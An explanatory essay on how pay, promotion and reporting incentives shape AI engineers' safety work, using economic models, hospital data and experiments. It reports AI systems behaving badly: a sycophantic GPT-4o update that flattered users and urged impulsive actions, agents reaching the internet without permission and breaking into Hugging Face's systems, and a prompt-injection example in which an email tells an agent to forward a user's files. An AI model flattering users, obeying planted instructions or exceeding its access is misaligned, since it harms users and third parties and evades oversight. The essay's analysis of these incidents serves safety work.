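# Incentives for Engineers to Make AI Systems Robust and Safe

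## What engineers are rewarded for, and how a safety problem gets fixed

Companies that build AI systems rely on their engineers to notice and fix bad behavior in those systems. Whether an engineer spends a week on such a fault, or mentions it at all, depends partly on what the employer rewards and punishes. Researchers who study safety incentives try to find out which rewards lead to safer systems and which only teach people to keep quiet. Factories, airlines and hospitals have struggled with this question for decades, and much of the best evidence comes from them.

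### Robustness and safety work

Robustness is how well an AI system keeps working as intended under unusual inputs, changed conditions or deliberate attack. Safety work is all work that finds, reports, prevents or fixes ways an AI system could cause harm, including work on robustness. Some people do safety work as their whole job. *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner* (Rismani and Moon, 2023) describes seven occupations in "responsible AI", the industry's name for work on the ethical and social effects of its products, based on 79 job postings and 14 interviews. One is an engineer who builds tools to monitor models for faults such as bias. But safety work also falls to engineers whose main job is the product itself, and they may leave it undone.

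An AI agent that reads web pages or email for a user will eventually meet text planted by an attacker. CyberScoop describes prompt injection as a technique that hides malicious instructions inside ordinary online content. An email might, for instance, contain a line telling the agent to forward the user's files. To harden a model against manipulated inputs, engineers attack it themselves to find inputs that it wrongly obeys (red-teaming), train it on those attacks until it ignores them (adversarial training), add safeguards around it, and attack again. OpenAI did this with the agent in its Atlas browser. After automated red-teaming turned up a new class of injections, the company shipped a retrained model with stronger safeguards. It has since trained a model to find such attacks, and OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* describes using that model to train GPT‑5.6 to resist them.

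General progress in AI does not automatically make models more robust. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a report on Google's Gemini models, describes dramatic gains in general capability with no similar gain in robustness to injections. It also cites earlier work in which adversarial training often caused a small but noticeable drop in a model's general performance. An engineer who makes a model more robust may therefore deliver one that scores slightly worse on the tests that get the most attention. Success is also hard to prove. The Gemini report stresses the need to test against attackers who adapt to the defence, because testing against a fixed list of old attacks can make a model look more robust than it is. OpenAI says that its latest models have already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so a high score on them no longer distinguishes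 a strong defence from a mediocre one.

Before a release, a team runs the model through tests and logs what it does. Suppose an engineer reading the log of a coding test finds that the model tried to open a network connection the task didn't need. This may be a quirk of the test set-up, or the model may do the same thing on a customer's machine. To find out, the engineer has to reproduce the behaviour, check whether the set-up invited it, search other logs for the same pattern and perhaps ask to delay the release. If it turns out to be a false alarm, the engineer has spent several days on it and has nothing to present.

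### The parts of a reward structure

An engineer's reward structure is everything the engineer gains or loses from a choice at work. Bonuses, promotions, credit for launches and access to computing resources depend most on output that a manager can see. Managers commonly tie bonuses to a performance rating or to targets. Promotion usually requires a list of accomplishments, and a launched feature with a usage figure is easy to list. Training and testing a large model both require scarce, specialised chips, and a team that promises a better product can more easily justify getting them than a team that wants to repeat a test.

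Salary changes slowly and depends little on any single piece of work. Equity, meaning shares in the company, depends on how the whole firm does, so it gives an engineer a stake both in impressive launches and in avoiding a disaster, though one person's effect on the share price is usually tiny. Unvested equity, shares that the company has promised but that the engineer loses by leaving before a set date, has a stronger influence because it makes dismissal cost the engineer much more than the lost salary. The risk of dismissal depends more on what a manager can see, and a missed deadline or an awkward colleague is easier to observe than an accident that never happened. Respect from peers can reward less visible work, since colleagues who know the code can admire a careful investigation that appears in no performance report, although they may admire it less if it delays their own launch.

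*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 26 people at 19 organisations, most of them in the United States. Interviewees most commonly said that their employers measured them on work that generates revenue. Eleven of the 26 did their responsible-AI work as volunteers outside their official job, and one said that many volunteers had trouble fitting it into their performance evaluations. The interviews date from late 2019, and the researchers recruited participants partly through other participants' recommendations, so the proportions do not describe the industry as a whole. In *Beyond the Algorithm*, a practitioner study from 2026, participants similarly described workplaces that put speed, scale and measurable performance ahead of sustained ethical reflection. Economists use the term "multitask problem" for the danger that rewarding an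 easily measured task will draw effort away from one that is harder to measure.

### One problem, from noticing to fixing

Fixing a safety problem takes four steps. Someone notices it, someone reports it, someone with authority prioritizes it over other work, and engineers fix it and check that the fix holds. Rewards can help or block each step.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) documents one problem from start to finish. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT‑4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

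OpenAI has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, and a few of them felt that this one was slightly off. Noticing this kind of problem takes skill and plenty of time. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, says that weird models are common in development and that it can be very hard to identify what is wrong with one. An employer that gives credit only for completed test suites gives nobody a reason to spend hours talking to a model that has passed them all.

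The testers reported their unease, but mostly as a concern about tone and style. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. A vague report is easy to set aside, but a precise one can take days of work, so a reward for reporting could make the effort worthwhile. Fear of a manager's reaction discourages reporting. So does uncertainty about who is responsible: one person Rakova and colleagues interviewed said that anyone raising a new kind of concern ran into the question "Whose job is this?"

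OpenAI then had to decide whether to give priority to good test results or to the unfavorable impressions of a few testers. The automated evaluations looked good, and so did the A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares their responses with those to the old one. OpenAI launched the update, and now says this was the wrong decision. According to OpenAI, the update's training had included a new signal drawn from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its A/B tests look at the same kind of rating. User approval therefore helped both to shape the model and to clear it for release.

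OpenAI does not discuss anyone's pay or promotion, so we cannot tell from this case whether a bonus swayed the decision. The case does show that favourable numbers outweighed a sound judgement that nobody could quantify. An engineer whose promotion depends on launches has a personal reason to favour the numbers too. The pressure to release need not involve user metrics. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal team at OpenAI saw AI agents reaching the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alarm over suspicious agent activity in June 2026. People had noticed the problem, but it still lacked priority, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. In July the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

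Leaders often prioritise work when they can see demand for it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical studies, cites a case in which work on making models explain their outputs gained support once customers' demand for it became visible. Customers don't ask for fixes to safety faults they haven't yet met. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on lessons from past disasters, argues that better organisational processes can weaken the incentive to "always ship" and help engineers push back, but only where leaders commit to making this a priority.

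OpenAI repaired the fault quickly once it was public. The company finished the rollout on a Friday, changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday, and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. Preventing a recurrence required slower work. OpenAI committed to adding sycophancy tests to its release process and to treating behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B results look good. Employers tend to notice the quick repair and overlook the work of preventing a recurrence. If a manager counts closed reports, engineers gain by closing them fast, whether or not the fault comes back.

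Hospitals have unusually good figures on how many safety problems never get fixed. For HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the inspector general of the US health department first compiled a list of harm events among patients and then asked the hospitals what they had recorded. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that the hospitals' systems missed 49 percent of 266 events and definitely captured 94, while the status of another 16 percent was unclear. Hospitals investigated 17 of the 48 captured events that had enough information to follow up, and 11 of those investigations led to a change. If those 48 were typical of captured events, somewhere between 8 and 12 of every 100 harm events led to a change.

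Incentives explain only part of that loss. Staff had not considered 46 percent of the missed events to be harm, and another 18 percent were of a kind the hospital did not normally record. A cash reward does little to increase reporting by people who do not think they have anything to report. AI engineers face the same difficulty when a model seems odd but has no obvious fault to report.

### Ways to change the rewards

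Organisations and governments have tried mechanisms that add rewards, remove penalties or give someone new powers.

- Outcome rewards pay for a recorded safety result, such as a low number of incidents.
- Reporting rewards pay people for disclosing a problem, whatever the safety record looks like afterwards.
- Promotion criteria can give a prevented failure the same weight as a launch.
- Bounties go to whoever first reports a valid flaw, often someone outside the company.
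- An error budget fixes how much failure a service may have in a period, and once the service has used it up, new releases stop until reliability recovers.
- Protected reporting shields people who report their own or others' errors from punishment, within stated limits.
- Authority to stop a release lets a particular person or group hold a product back until engineers have dealt with a problem.
- Whistleblower awards pay people who bring evidence of a company's wrongdoing to the authorities.

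Most of these incentives act on one or two of the steps. For example, bounties reward noticing and reporting, while an error budget settles disputes about priority in advance. An employer can base outcome rewards only on the incidents it knows about, although such rewards appear to cover every step, since an incident that never happens needs no report or repair.

### Why counts of problems mislead

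The number of problems in a company's records is the product of two quantities:

recorded problems = problems that occur × reporting rate

The reporting rate is the share of actual problems that people report. It falls when people hide problems they have seen or stop looking for new ones.

Suppose 100 problems occur in a year and staff report 60 percent of them. Management then offers a bonus for a low problem count, and the reporting rate falls to 30 percent. At another company, management protects people who report problems, and the rate rises to 90 percent.

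| Situation | Problems that occur | Reporting rate | Recorded problems | Unrecorded problems |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting point | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| Bonus for a low count | 100 | 30% | 30 | 70 |
| Protection for reporters | 100 | 90% | 90 | 10 |
| Protection, after repairs | 80 | 90% | 72 | 8 |

The bonus halves the number of recorded problems without improving safety. If anything, the company is worse off, because it can't repair the 30 problems that now go unreported. Protection raises the count from 60 to 90, although the company is no less safe. The last row adds a year in which engineers use the extra reports to remove a fifth of the problems. The company is now safer than it was at the start, but it has 72 recorded problems instead of the original 60, so a manager who sees only the recorded column would reward a less safe company.

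In the 1990s, Amy Edmondson expected better-led hospital nursing units to have fewer drug errors, but found that they had more detected ones. According to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 paper, the rate of detected errors across eight units correlated at 0.74 with how highly staff rated their nurse manager's coaching. Edmondson explained that staff under such managers were more willing to report errors. The correlation was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 and not statistically significant for those that reviewers also found in patients' charts, which supports her explanation. Eight units is a very small sample, and Edmondson stressed that her data could not separate errors made from errors detected. The data give good reason to think that reporting rates differ with leadership, but they cannot establish that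 the units with more detected errors were safer.

To separate the two quantities, someone must count problems without relying on the people whose reports are in question. The hospital inspectors could calculate a capture rate only because they had their own list of harm events. An AI company could have a second team reread a sample of test logs, or it could plant known faults in them. If staff report 12 of 20 planted faults, their reporting rate is about 60 percent, so 60 recorded problems suggest roughly 100 real ones. This estimate assumes that real faults are as easy to spot as planted ones, but they may well be harder.

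## What economic theory predicts

An employer that has estimated its reporting rate still has to work out which rewards would raise it. Economists study this question with principal-agent models, in which an employer (the principal) sets the pay and a worker (the agent) then does whatever suits her best, which the employer can only partly observe. These models leave out most of what happens in a real office, but economists can use them to derive exactly when a reward would work or backfire, and evidence can refute those predictions.

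### One engineer, two tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) analysed the multitask problem mathematically. One of its examples is a dispute over paying schoolteachers by their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill the skills on the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that this could happen even if the tests measured those skills perfectly.

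A small version of their model fits an AI engineer who divides her effort between features, f, and safety, s. Suppose she chooses the two amounts that make this expression as large as possible:

b_f f + b_s s − (f² + s²)/2 − g f s

b_f is what she gains from each unit of feature effort, through bonuses and promotion. Nobody pays her for safety, so b_s is only her own concern for it. The squared terms mean that each extra hour on a task is harder for her than the one before. The last term describes how much the tasks compete for her time. If g is 0, work on one doesn't make the other harder, and if g is close to 1, both draw on the same hours and attention.

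At her best choice, the gain from slightly more effort on each task equals its cost:

b_f = f + g s

b_s = s + g f

Solving the pair gives:

f = (b_f − g b_s)/(1 − g²)

s = (b_s − g b_f)/(1 − g²)

The reward for features appears in the second solution with a minus sign. Raising it lowers safety effort even though her concern for safety hasn't changed. With g = 0.5 and b_s = 0.5, the numbers are:

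| Reward for features (b_f) | Feature effort (f) | Safety effort (s) | Total effort |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The engineer's total effort rises by half, but she stops working on safety. A manager who looks only at hours and launches would conclude the bonus had worked.

These predictions depend on the tasks competing. Some work serves both tasks. For example, good logging speeds up debugging and exposes odd behaviour in a model. If the tasks complemented each other in this way, with g at −0.5, raising b_f from 0.5 to 1.0 would increase safety effort from 1.00 to 1.33. Adversarial training, by contrast, can lower the scores that engineers are promoted for.

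### Why weak rewards can be best

An employer can respond by paying for safety effort as well, but a reward based on a noisy measure depends partly on luck, and a worker who dislikes risk wants extra pay to accept it. Holmstrom and Milgrom therefore find that the best reward for a task shrinks as the task gets harder to measure. When nobody can measure the task at all, the best reward is zero, and the employer can encourage it only by making the competing task less lucrative.

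In the two-task example, if the employer measures feature work perfectly, their formula for the best reward reduces to:

best b_f = value of feature effort − g × value of safety effort

Suppose one unit of effort on either features or safety is worth 1 to the company, and g is 0.5. The company should then set b_f, the reward for feature work, at 0.5, half of what that work is worth. If it ignored the side effect and paid the full 1.0, it would get three times as much feature effort and no safety effort. The total value of both kinds of work, plus the engineer's own satisfaction and minus her cost of effort, is 0.67 with the weaker reward and 0.50 with the stronger one.

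Sometimes an employer does best by paying no bonus at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a homeowner who can tell whether a contractor finishes on time but can't measure his courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that care, and the contractor can switch his attention freely between the two, any bonus for punctuality will lead him to neglect care entirely. A flat wage is then best, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk. This result holds only because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point and will accept direction within it. Without that assumption, a contractor on a flat wage might do no work.

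The formula also depends on what safety is worth *to the company*. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that competition could lead AI companies to underinvest in safety, because being first to market may be profitable while some of the harm falls on people who never bought the product. A company in that position would choose a higher b_f than the public would want because doing so serves its own financial interests, so better bonus design can't fix the problem. Askell and colleagues say they analyze pessimistic scenarios with at least a moderate advantage to moving first, and they acknowledge that latecomers often do better.

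Besides setting pay, an employer in the model can split the work, giving the easily measured tasks to one person with strong incentives and the rest to another with weak ones. For an AI company, this suggests a safety team whose members have no stake in launch dates. Holmstrom and Milgrom also conclude that each task should be the responsibility of exactly one person, which would at least make it clear whose job a safety task is. But product engineers often see a fault first, and a separate team doesn't change what they gain by mentioning it.

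Employers can also restrict the tasks that compete with safety work. If a rule stops feature releases until a test is complete, an engineer gives up less by working on safety, since she has no launch to miss in the meantime. Holmstrom and Milgrom treat such restrictions as substitutes for bonuses and expect employers to use restrictions where performance is hard to measure.

Their own evidence is indirect. Managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay, while franchisees running nearly identical restaurants kept at least 90 percent of sales. Franchisees also own the long-term value of the business, so they have a reason not to damage it for short-term sales. Company shares are meant to give engineers the same reason to protect the company's long-term value.

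### A share in the team's result

Unlike a franchisee, who owns a whole restaurant's future profits, an engineer owns only a small share of her company's. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) studies what happens when many people contribute to one result. Suppose ten engineers split the value of their product equally, and one more day of testing would add $1,000 to it. The engineer who does the testing gets $100. If she values a day off at $300, she won't do it, even though the team as a whole would have gained $700 after subtracting the value of her day off.

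No rule that divides exactly what a team produces among its members can deter all of them from slacking. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of lecture notes on Holmstrom's paper, goes through the proof. The employer sees only the team's total output, so when output falls short, the employer can't tell who slacked. To deter everyone, a shortfall must reduce each member's pay by at least as much as that member would gain by slacking. If each of ten engineers would gain about as much as the team loses, total pay must fall by about ten times the shortfall. But when the team divides exactly what it produces, total pay falls only by the shortfall itself.

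An employer can discourage slacking by not always paying out everything the team earns. It can promise each engineer a bonus if the team reaches its target, and keep the money if the team misses. Each engineer then knows that her own slacking could lose her the entire bonus. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) shows that this remedy does not generally work when the workers dislike risk. *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* (Rasmusen and Zenger, 1990) finds that small teams can have more efficient incentive contracts than large ones when the employer sees only each team's joint output.

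Two of the assumptions fit AI safety poorly. In Border's version, output depends only on effort, so missing the target proves that someone shirked. AI incidents also depend on luck, so a careful team can have one while a careless team goes years without one. The model also assumes that workers can't see one another's effort, but engineers review each other's code and have a fair idea of who tests properly. Free-riding on a team of six may well be milder than the model implies. In a company of several thousand, though, shares alone seem very unlikely to make anyone repeat a tedious test.

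An all-or-nothing bonus for a clean safety record has the further drawback that anyone who reports a problem may cost every colleague their bonus.

### Paying for bad news

Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, studied what an employer must do to get bad news from a worker who would rather hide it. In their model, the worker first decides how hard to work on a project, then privately learns how likely it is to succeed and tells her employer. The employer lets the project continue or cancels it, and pays her based on what happened.

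Suppose an engineer gets a $40,000 bonus only if her project succeeds, then learns that its chance of success is 20 percent. She keeps quiet, because that earns her $8,000 on average, while she gets nothing if she speaks up and the employer cancels the project. An employer who wants to hear about every project with less than a 30 percent chance must pay $12,000 for a warning, which is 30 percent of the success bonus. She then speaks up if the chance is 20 percent and carries on if it is 50 percent. Pay is therefore highest for success, lower for an honest warning and lowest for failure without warning.

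The employer doesn't need to verify her hunch. Levitt and Snyder show that, with the same three wages, the employer could let her decide whether to cancel, and she would cancel exactly the projects the employer wanted cancelled. This is an argument for giving engineers authority to halt a release, if their pay makes halting it worthwhile.

However, a worker who can collect $12,000 for admitting that her project is failing has less reason to prevent the failure. Cancelling the project also means the employer never sees its outcome, which would have been the only evidence of how hard she worked. To keep her working hard, the employer has to raise the success bonus.

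An example shows how much. Let careful work cost the engineer $5,000 more than careless work. After careless work, every chance of success, x, from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After careful work, high chances are more common (the density is 2x), and the average is two-thirds. Levitt and Snyder's formulas then give these bonuses:

| Cancellation policy | Bonus for success | Payment for a warning | Average cost per project |
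|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Never cancel | $30,000 | None | $20,000 |
| Cancel below a 30% chance | $38,300 | $11,500 | $25,900 |
| Cancel below a 50% chance | $60,000 | $30,000 | $42,500 |

Warnings that lead to cancellation quickly become expensive, so Levitt and Snyder conclude that an employer does best to promise to continue some projects it expects to lose money. If it can't make that promise credible, it may do better not to seek warnings.

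That advice does not apply to dangerous AI models. In Levitt and Snyder's model, the employer bears the whole loss from a bad project, but a bad release can injure people outside the company, so it is safer to conclude that the company should stop the release and accept the higher wage bill. The model also assumes that the worker learns the project's odds of success without effort, but OpenAI's testers had to work even for a vague sense that something was wrong. A payment for warnings would therefore have to cover the effort of looking for problems as well as the discomfort of reporting them.

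Levitt and Snyder add an exception that supports using independent auditors. Auditors who had no part in a project lose nothing by criticising it, so they need no special reward to report bad news, until they discover a mistake of their own.

### When a reward weakens the motive

In the theories described so far, money always adds to a worker's reasons for doing something. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2003) explains how it can also take reasons away. A worker may not know how pleasant or worthwhile a task is, or how good she will be at it, and her employer may know more. If employers tend to offer bonuses for dull tasks or to workers whose ability they doubt, she will take a bonus as a sign that the task is dull or that her employer doubts her. The bonus may still increase her effort while it lasts, but her lower opinion of the task or of her own ability remains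 after it ends.

Crowding out happens by this route only if the employer knows something that the worker doesn't and is more inclined to offer the reward when the task is unattractive or the worker is less able. If employers instead save rewards for promising people, workers will, by the same reasoning, find a reward encouraging.

A small reward for safety work can lead to less safety effort than either a large reward or none. In the two-task example, b_f and b_s were both 0.5, and the engineer's safety effort was 0.33. Suppose the company adds a reward of 0.1 for each logged investigation, and this reduces her own concern for safety by 0.2. Her total reason to work on safety falls to 0.4, and her safety effort falls to 0.20. If the company later drops the reward and her concern doesn't recover, her effort falls to 0.07. A reward of 0.4 would have raised her effort to 0.60 despite the same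 loss of concern.

It is unclear whether the first condition holds in AI companies. A senior engineer usually knows more than her manager about how interesting an investigation will be, so she learns little from his offer. A new recruit to a safety team is less able to judge this, and Bénabou and Tirole expect the employer's advantage in information to matter more in new occupations than in standardised jobs.

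Rewards can also undermine motivation without such an advantage. In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, Bénabou and Tirole consider people who want to look generous to others or to themselves. Once a good deed pays, observers can't tell whether the person did it for the money, so they respect it less. This loss of respect can cancel part of the reward's effect or outweigh it. In a Swiss survey that their 2003 paper cites, support for a local nuclear waste site fell by half when the government offered compensation. Similarly, colleagues may admire an engineer who delays a launch on principle but suspect her motives if she collects $10,000 for the delay. A confidential payment might avoid some of this, but she would still know she had been paid, which could make her doubt her own motives.

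### Why prevention earns no credit

An employer may want to reward prevention and still fail to, because nobody can point to an accident that didn't happen. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) takes its title from a remark by an engineer at a car company. Repenning and Sterman conducted more than a dozen case studies in industries from semiconductors to oil, and built a model of how teams get stuck.

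In the model, output depends on how long people work and on the capability of their process. Capability builds up slowly when people spend time on maintenance, training and finding root causes, and it decays when they don't. A team that falls behind can close the gap at once by skipping this improvement work. Output rises immediately and capability barely changes at first, so the shortcut seems to have no downside. Then capability declines, the gap returns larger than before, and the team has even less time for improvement. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap. To escape it, a team has to accept lower output before output can recover. For something as complex as product development, they estimate that the delay can be several years or more.

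Managers can draw the wrong conclusion from all this. In one of Repenning and Sterman's illustrations, a team needs six more productive hours per person each week, so the manager applies pressure. Staff find two hours by taking fewer breaks and the other four by quietly cutting improvement work. The manager sees a six-hour gain, concludes that people had been slacking, and presses harder next time. At one firm, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because each of them hid known defects, hoping someone else's would be discovered first.

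Promotions then perpetuate the trap, because companies that depend on emergency repairs promote the people who perform them, and those people go on to favour others like themselves. In an AI team, the improvement work that is easy to skip includes maintaining safety tests and finding out why a model misbehaved, rather than just patching the one bad answer. An engineer who patches a bad answer overnight can cite the fix at her next review, while a colleague whose test prevented a similar failure has no visible result to cite.

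This account is based on interviews, company records and simulations. Repenning and Sterman report seeing the pattern in almost every organisation they studied, which is suggestive, but they did not assign some teams to work under pressure and leave others alone. The model also assumes that managers can't see the shortcuts. Software teams keep a record of every change to their code and tests, so a manager who looked for shortcuts could find them more easily than a factory manager could.

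### Failures that arrive after payday

Most performance reviews come once a year, and a rare failure may take much longer to appear. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider their model best suited to analyzing pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year.

Suppose a careful release has a 1 percent chance of serious failure in each year after launch and a careless one has a 2 percent chance. At the first annual review, 98 of every 100 careless engineers have a clean record. If being careful costs an engineer $5,000 in extra effort, the penalty for a failure in the first year would have to reach $500,000 to make care worthwhile, because care lowers the chance of failure that year by only one percentage point.

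Deferring pay reduces the amount that must be at stake. If the company holds back part of an engineer's pay for four years and cancels it after a failure, her chance of losing it is 3.9 percent with care and 7.8 percent without. About $131,000 would then be enough, which is large but possible at a company that pays heavily in shares. Ordinary unvested equity doesn't create this incentive, because an engineer who stays receives it on schedule however her release turns out. The deferred pay would have to depend on how the release turned out and remain at risk after she left.

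Even then, a careful engineer would lose the money about 4 percent of the time through no fault of her own, and she would want higher pay to accept that risk. Engineers who work in teams would need much more at stake. If fifty engineers contribute equally to the safety of a release, each controls a fiftieth of the difference and would need about $6.5 million at stake.

With a clawback, a company tries to recover pay that an employee has already received, so in principle it can reach people who have left. The main obstacle is the floor on pay. Levitt and Snyder assume that pay can't fall below some level, because of the law or because workers have limited wealth, and they show that the freedom to quit for another job has the same effect. A clawback is meant to reduce pay below that floor, but the company can recover only what the engineer still has and a court will let it take.

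Both schemes also give engineers a new reason to keep quiet about flaws. Suppose the engineer stands to lose the $131,000 whenever a serious flaw comes to light, and in the second year she finds one that has a 20 percent chance of surfacing without her. Keeping quiet costs her about $26,000 on average, while reporting the flaw costs her the full $131,000. To get her to report it, the company must let her keep at least four-fifths of the money when she comes forward. This weakens the original incentive, since a careless engineer can limit her losses by confessing, but a company that takes the money from people who report flaws will learn about those flaws from customers instead of its engineers.

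Deferred pay is therefore a plausible answer to the timing problem for a few senior people who decide on releases, if the company takes it away for concealment and not simply for failure. It looks weak for a large engineering team. Like unvested equity, it also gives engineers more to lose if they annoy a manager with bad news.

### Predictions and doubtful assumptions

The models make claims that could turn out false.

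| Model | Prediction | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Holmstrom and Milgrom | Stronger rewards for measured output reduce unmeasured quality when the two compete for time | Output rises and quality holds, although both draw on the same hours |
| Levitt and Snyder | People report more when a warning pays better than silence | Reporting stays flat when reporters gain pay or protection |
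| Holmstrom | A shared bonus has less effect on each person as the group grows | Bonuses work as well in very large groups as in small ones |
| Bénabou and Tirole | A reward can leave people less willing to do a task once it ends | Effort stays at or above its old level after the reward stops |
| Repenning and Sterman | Pressure for output raises it at first and lowers it later | The gains last for years without extra improvement work |

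Researchers have tested some of these claims directly in factories and laboratories. For example, where workers get bonuses for low injury counts, researchers can test whether people hide bad news when reporting it would cost them money.

Unlike the workers in most of these models, many AI engineers care a great deal about what they build. Askell and colleagues make this point about technology employees in general, and the volunteers whom Rakova and colleagues interviewed are an example. In the two-task model, a badly designed bonus still reduces these engineers' safety effort as much as it reduces that of less concerned colleagues. Raising an engineer's concern for safety from 0.5 to 0.9 makes her do much more safety work at every level of pay. But when b_f rises from 0.5 to 1.0, her safety effort falls by 0.33 at either level of concern, starting from 0.87 if her concern is 0.9 and from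 0.33 if it is 0.5.

Strong motivation may also draw engineers away from safety work. Many engineers are fascinated by making models more capable, and that fascination enters b_f just as a bonus does, so a company could abolish every launch bonus and still see safety work neglected. Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for a flat wage assumes that a worker without bonuses is indifferent between tasks and will do whichever ones her employer chooses. That seems doubtful for someone who joined the company to build the world's most capable model.

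In Levitt and Snyder's model, the employer always benefits from hearing bad news early. But a manager whose own promotion depends on the launch may prefer not to hear it. An engineer who suspects this will put less trust in any reward the company has promised her for speaking up.

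## What controlled experiments have found

An experimenter can test these predictions by giving a reward or penalty to some people and not others, then comparing what they do. If people are assigned at random, differences in talent and character should roughly even out between the groups. Economists have run such experiments in factories, schools and laboratories, and information systems researchers have run them on failing software projects. Few participants had nearly as much to lose as an engineer who delays a launch.

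### Fast work and hidden faults

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018) tested Holmstrom and Milgrom's main prediction on 126 workers in five Chinese factories that made clocks and electronics. The workers packed products or assembled small parts, and managers counted each worker's output. Managers knew much less about quality, because the factories sampled at most 5 percent of the goods and didn't record who had made them. So the researchers hired inspectors to secretly check every item and trace each defect to a worker.

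After a baseline period, a random half of the workers could earn a bonus for each unit above an hourly target. It came to about 40 percent of base pay on average. The other half got only a letter encouraging them to work hard, and then the groups swapped. The letter was there because attention from management can raise effort without any money, and output did rise by about 9 percent when workers received the letter alone. In a 2015 draft, Hong and colleagues give these effects of the bonus compared with the letter:

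| Workers' usual pay | Change in output | Change in defect rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hourly wage | +29.0% | +97.0% |
| Piece rate (pay per unit) | +3.7% | Not statistically significant |
| All workers | +16.2% | +72.4% |

Workers on an hourly wage behaved as the two-task model predicts. Those on piece rates hardly changed their behavior, perhaps because they were already working near their limit. But the researchers didn't choose how each factory paid its workers, so another difference between the factories could explain the gap.

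The defect figures look more dramatic than they are because they come from a statistical model that measures proportional changes. About a quarter of the hourly records had no defects, so one extra defect could count as an enormous rise. On simple averages, workers made 1.2 percent of all possible defects with the letter and 1.6 percent with the bonus, a gap that fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern when they used the plain defect rate in their model, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Output rose even after they subtracted the faulty work, so the bonus may well have suited a clock factory, but an AI company can't write off a dangerous fault as easily.

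The hourly workers neglected quality when they had reason to think nobody could trace it to them. In an earlier experiment at one of the same factories, managers could see the quality of the work, and a bonus for quantity did it no detectable harm. Hong and colleagues also describe an experiment with academics, whose work is closer to engineering, in which the *Journal of Public Economics* paid referees to meet a deadline. The referees submitted their reports faster. Their advice to the editor, who knew their names, was as good as before, but their comments to the authors, who didn't, became slightly shorter. Experiments in Kenya and India found that paying teachers for results raised the rewarded scores without lowering others, contrary to what opponents of test-based pay had feared.

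This suggests that AI companies could take the simple precaution of listing in the release record who tested what. A skipped check may leave no trace in the code history, but the list would make it easier to notice, so a launch bonus should do less damage. The factory experiment can't show how much less, because each worker had the bonus for only six to eight hours and packing clocks takes little judgement. It is also unclear which workers an AI engineer resembles. Her salary, like an hourly wage, doesn't depend directly on output, but if her promotion already depends on launches, she may have moved her effort away from safety long before anyone offers her a bonus.

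### When a fine becomes a price

*A Fine Is a Price*, by Gneezy and Rustichini, is a well-known test of Bénabou and Tirole's claim that money can weaken a motive. It studied about ten Israeli day-care centres, where parents sometimes collected their children late and a teacher had to stay behind. Gneezy and Rustichini counted the late parents for four weeks, then introduced a fine for twelve weeks of 10 shekels per child for parents who came more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents rose significantly, and it didn't fall again when the fine ended.

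Gneezy and Rustichini argue that a penalty can change what people know. Before the fine, a parent could only guess how much the centre minded lateness and what it might do if lateness continued. Parents could infer from the small fine that lateness wasn't very serious and that nothing worse would follow. An AI company could make the same mistake by deducting a small sum from a team's bonus for each safety test the team skips. The team may conclude that skipping tests is acceptable as long as it pays, and may go on thinking so after the company ends the deductions.

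This is weak evidence for a general law about incentives. The study covered few centres and recorded only a weekly average for each. In *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) set out to replace those weekly averages with more detailed records. The parents were also customers, so the centres could not offer them job promotions.

Money doesn't always crowd out other motives. In a laboratory experiment on tax evasion, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020, *Motivating Whistleblowers*) found that rewards made participants much more willing to report another person's tax declaration, with little sign of crowding out. A payment for reporting can change how a person feels about reporting, but it doesn't give her permission to do something she had felt bad about, as the fine did for parents.

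### Bad news about a software project

Role-playing experiments on software projects have studied people's reluctance to pass on bad news, which researchers call the "mum effect". Participants are put in much the same position as an engineer who finds a fault just before a launch. They read about a troubled project, imagine that they work on it and say how willing they would be to report its true state. The researchers change a detail of the story and compare the answers. For example, *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under* (Smith, Keil and Depledge, 2001) varied how much damage would follow if the person kept quiet.

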